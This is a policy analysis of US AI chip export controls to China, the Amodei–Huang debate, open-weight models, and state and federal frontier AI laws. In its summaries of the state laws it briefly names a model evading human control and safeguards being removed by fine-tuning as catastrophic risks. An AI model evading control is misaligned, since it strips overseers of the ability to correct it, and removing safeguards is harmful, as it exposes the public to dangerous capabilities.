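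He gave no figures for Chinese production, but the available estimates support him. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C does about four-fifths as many operations per second as an H200, so that output would equal about 475,000 H200s, fewer than the number waiting in Hong Kong. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Huawei may have missed or exceeded its plan.

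Chinese developers have said the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models, partly because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the best American laboratories within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that serving customers used most of Alibaba's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win support from their government, but DeepSeek's admission is more convincing because it appeared in a list of its model's weaknesses.

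Kimi K3 is harder for Amodei to explain. It came close to the best American models in July 2026, almost four years after the controls began. If Moonshot used restricted chips and distilled Fable, as the White House alleged, K3 is evidence that the company got around the controls, but little evidence of how well they would work if the government enforced them properly. Amodei responds to such cases by calling for better enforcement, and the November rule is an attempt at that.

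But even with perfect enforcement, Chinese laboratories could still train a model good enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. If 10,000 H200s can do K3's main training run in 54 days, Huawei could supply equivalent hardware with less than 3 percent of its planned output for 2026. The laboratories would have far fewer chips for experiments and for customers, and probably could not train the largest models as quickly. Amodei's case is therefore strong for his main fear, that China will overtake the United States, and weaker for his second, that people will misuse open weights. He himself claims only an indirect benefit against misuse.

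### Huang's case for selling

Huang argues that the United States keeps more influence by supplying China than by leaving the market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. In December he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching to other chips difficult. If Chinese companies have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software instead, and Huawei might later sell its chips and software together to the rest of the world.

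When the administration allowed H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That reassurance does not apply to the H200, which is one generation behind the best.

The best evidence against the plan is that China has declined most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The Chinese government can prevent the dependence that Lutnick wanted by refusing imports. It had strong reasons to refuse them after Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again within three months.

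Huawei already has a protected market. James reported in August that domestic chips were cornering the Chinese market, although H200s were legal to buy with an American licence. Beijing enforced this protection, though American restrictions probably encouraged it. Extra customers may not help Huawei much in the short run. If it can already sell every chip it makes, manufacturing equipment limits its output more than demand does. In that case, Congress's proposed limits on that equipment would matter more to Huawei than a ban on H200s.

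Huang may be right in the long run. More revenue would help Chinese chip makers pay for research, and more users would help them find faults in their software. But the administration's policy of allowing sales to China also left fewer chips for American buyers. Kress said demand for Nvidia's newer chips was high enough that losing Chinese sales would not hurt total revenue. That makes it harder to argue that American technology leadership depends on selling to China.

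The government's direct gain was small. Its quarter of the $2.4 billion was $600 million, less than many companies spend on a single AI data centre.

### Does either control decide who leads?

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* rejects the assumption behind both positions. It argues that export controls no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers around the world now improve and adapt one another's open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. The essay accepts that export controls can delay China and impose real costs where China depends on foreign chip-making machines, but it recommends that Washington put more effort into attracting researchers, funding universities and getting allies to adopt American technology.

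The download figures are good evidence of popularity, but they do not measure which country has the most capable models, which is Amodei's concern. A student's download of a small Qwen model to summarise documents counts as much as a download of Kimi K3, and a secret military model would not appear at all. China could lead in the use of open models while the United States kept the strongest closed ones, which was roughly the situation in late 2026.

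The essay is also too quick to treat Chinese progress as independent of American hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. If Moonshot and others used Blackwell chips, as reported, their progress depended on access that Washington can now restrict. Nobody can measure how much the 2022 controls slowed China, because Chinese companies kept getting American chips through sales, smuggling and rental.

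The November rule should provide better evidence. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented Blackwell chips in February and their models fall further behind during 2027, Amodei was right about how much chips matter. If the lag stays at about four to seven months, the case for relying on chip controls will be much weaker. This test will be imperfect because Chinese chip production is growing and an agreement between Trump and Xi could loosen the rule again.

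### Who gains from which policy

Nvidia gains from both open weights and chip sales. A Chinese laboratory may buy its chips and publish a model that thousands of other companies need Nvidia chips to run. Huang organised the July letter defending open weights, and his company lobbied in 2025 against an earlier bill to limit chip exports. At the December hearing, Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting that bill and now claimed to support such measures. Huang said he didn't recall the comment Banks asked about.

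Nvidia changed its public position within weeks. On November 30 it promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identities and locations, and said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Hearings were due that week and the sales had already been halted, so Nvidia gave up little by making these promises. They may still help enforcement, since Nvidia knows more than BIS about where its chips go.

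Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from limits on both chips and open weights. They compete with Chinese laboratories for customers and with everyone for chips, so a ban on chip exports to China would weaken rivals and leave more hardware for American buyers. Amodei has made the same argument for years, which counts in his favour, but it has also suited Anthropic's interests throughout.

Meta would do best under a different combination of policies, one that allows open weights and strictly limits chip sales to China. It publishes models that compete with Chinese ones for developers, and it buys chips rather than selling them. The White House's AI Action Plan came close to this combination in July 2025 by promoting American open models and calling for stricter enforcement of chip controls. The week before, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

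## Do state laws and bills in Congress treat open and closed models alike?

The federal review leaves out open-weight models, but California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that apply to open and closed models alike. These laws mostly require companies to disclose risks, and they don't let a state block the release of a dangerous model. Members of Congress have proposed federal testing and a ban on some kinds of AI, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

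### The three state laws

All three laws cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The California, New York and Illinois measures cover open models through their definitions of "deploy". In the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it means making a frontier model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a model's weights allows all of these, so it counts as deployment. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety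 Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state Senate passed has nearly the same one. New York exempts academic research at its universities, but not open-weight developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes | Yes |
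| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Applies to published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

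The state laws let developers disregard dangerous information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Meta, for example, could not disregard a weapons recipe just because Kimi K3 would give the same one. NTIA's idea of marginal risk was more lenient, because it also took account of weights already in circulation.

Illinois adds an outside audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference among the three laws. In the Senate's version, the auditor sees unredacted documents, and its pay can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to test the model.

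The duties that apply after release suit closed models better. A company that hosts its model may notice an attack in its own records, while one that has published the weights usually has to be told. The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. Developers must also describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so this duty doesn't cover weights they have chosen to publish.

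The laws distinguish much more by revenue than by openness. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. In California it must post basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment. Only large developers face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

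Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hugging Face therefore has no duties under that law for the models it distributes. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning probably has none either.

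Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover foreign developers if people in these states can use their models. But the best Chinese open models may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. K3's main training run may have taken less than a fifth of that, in which case later training would have to take more than four times as much computing as the main run to bring the model under the laws. K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, might therefore fall outside all three laws.

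Starting in January 2027, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the Legislature would still have to change the law.

### SB 1047 and the "kill switch"

In 2024, California's Legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Supporters of open models objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement would effectively ban publishing weights.

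The text of SB 1047 didn't require developers to shut down copies of a model outside their control. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill, in which a full shutdown covers training and any models or modified copies "controlled by a developer". A California Assembly committee paper assured the open-source community that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also describes the duty as limited to copies the developer controls.

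Open developers had a better reason to oppose SB 1047's clause barring the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it, or a copy someone else had modified, would cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. A closed developer could point to its filters and its power to close accounts, but an open developer's safety plan would have had to cover what strangers could do after retraining the model.

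That would have been a heavy burden, but it addressed the main danger of open weights. It would also have required tests similar to those OpenAI voluntarily ran on gpt-oss.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then based SB 53 on an expert report that emphasised transparency. The new law has no shutdown requirement, no ban on dangerous releases and no rules about copies that other people modify.

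New York also scaled back its rules. The bill its Legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta helped found, warned in its *RAISE Act Campaign* of a "chilling effect" on open source. The amended law does not include the prohibition on deployment.

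Both states thus avoided a dispute over open weights by giving up the power to stop any dangerous release, open or closed. So SB 53 did not require Meta to test malicious fine-tuning before it published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. SB 1047 would have required Meta to assess the risks of such fine-tuning if the model was large and expensive enough to be covered.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in Massachusetts

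OpenAI and Anthropic supported different versions of a Massachusetts bill in July 2026. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. The version OpenAI endorsed had neither provision, Axios reported.

A week or so earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had explained the company's approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He urged states to pass matching laws that would together create a national standard, a strategy he called "reverse federalism". He accepted audits like those in Illinois but thought states should not "conduct highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts".

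Lehane is right that federal testers have advantages, including access to classified information. But his argument is weaker because the federal review is voluntary, and it focuses on hacking and exempts open models. OpenAI would also save money by facing one set of tests instead of several, while Anthropic was supporting a rule that would raise its own costs.

The state Senate passed a testing requirement on July 24 as part of a large economic development bill. By September, the proposal called for evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google joined OpenAI in opposing the proposal.

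Repeated tests would be most useful for hosted models. After a developer publishes a model's weights, further tests could only warn defenders, so the first test would matter most for these models, and only if it happened before publication.

The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators have been trying to reconcile it with the Senate version since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck on December 3. Unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, the bill dies.

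### Testing and bans in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who have led the main bipartisan effort in the House, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Among other things, it would permanently establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte and Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, cited the break-in as a reason to act.

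The bill would also let the government issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes protections that Anthropic lacked in June. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Each violation could cost $10 million a day.

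An emergency order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to send another letter like the one that shut down Fable 5, because it could again cite foreign military intelligence instead. An emergency order would also do little about weights already published.

Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing before release would go further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

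Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 expire, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

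A ban on building a model would stop open and closed releases equally, because there would be nothing to release. However, if Reason is right that some existing models already have the forbidden traits, the ban could shut down the closed ones but not the open ones. Foreign developers could also keep publishing. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

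Software companies are already lobbying against restrictions on open models. Their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, asked lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to open weights, arguing that lower costs and other benefits reach every industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Many software companies build products on models they didn't train, so cheaper models help them directly. Lower costs are a good reason not to ban open models, but they don't show that testing models before release would be too expensive.

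### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but it failed to pass a moratorium on them in 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law is invalid.

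Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper thought the suspension could cover all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The word "new" suggests that existing laws might survive, but a later one in Massachusetts might not.

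Supporters want to spare companies from following up to 50 different sets of rules. This aim is reasonable, and the state laws already partly allow for it. In all three states, a developer can meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

Overriding the state laws would especially affect open models, because the federal review doesn't cover them. If Congress removed the states' requirements without replacing them, a large American developer could publish a frontier model's weights without having to disclose any assessment of the model's risks.

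### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and predicts hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's approval.

Committees could demand the text of the August framework, the government's evaluation of Fable 5, and messages about which companies got new models first. The White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, and enforcing a subpoena against it can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Donald McGahn in April 2019 and couldn't question him until June 2021.

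Committees may get the documents faster from companies, which can't claim executive privilege. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all saw a draft of the framework. Committees could also ask them under oath whether they felt free to refuse the government's requests. Some of the documents may be classified, but members of Congress can read those in closed sessions.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helped design the review. Senators could use confirmation hearings to ask for commitments about how the agency will treat open models.

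Democrats alone can't require testing, ban a model or repeal the open-weight exemption. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

The state laws may give the new majorities in Congress their best leverage. Trump needs Congress to override those laws, and the majorities can refuse unless he accepts federal testing. If they make that trade, they will have to decide whether the tests cover open models, which the state laws now treat the same as closed ones.
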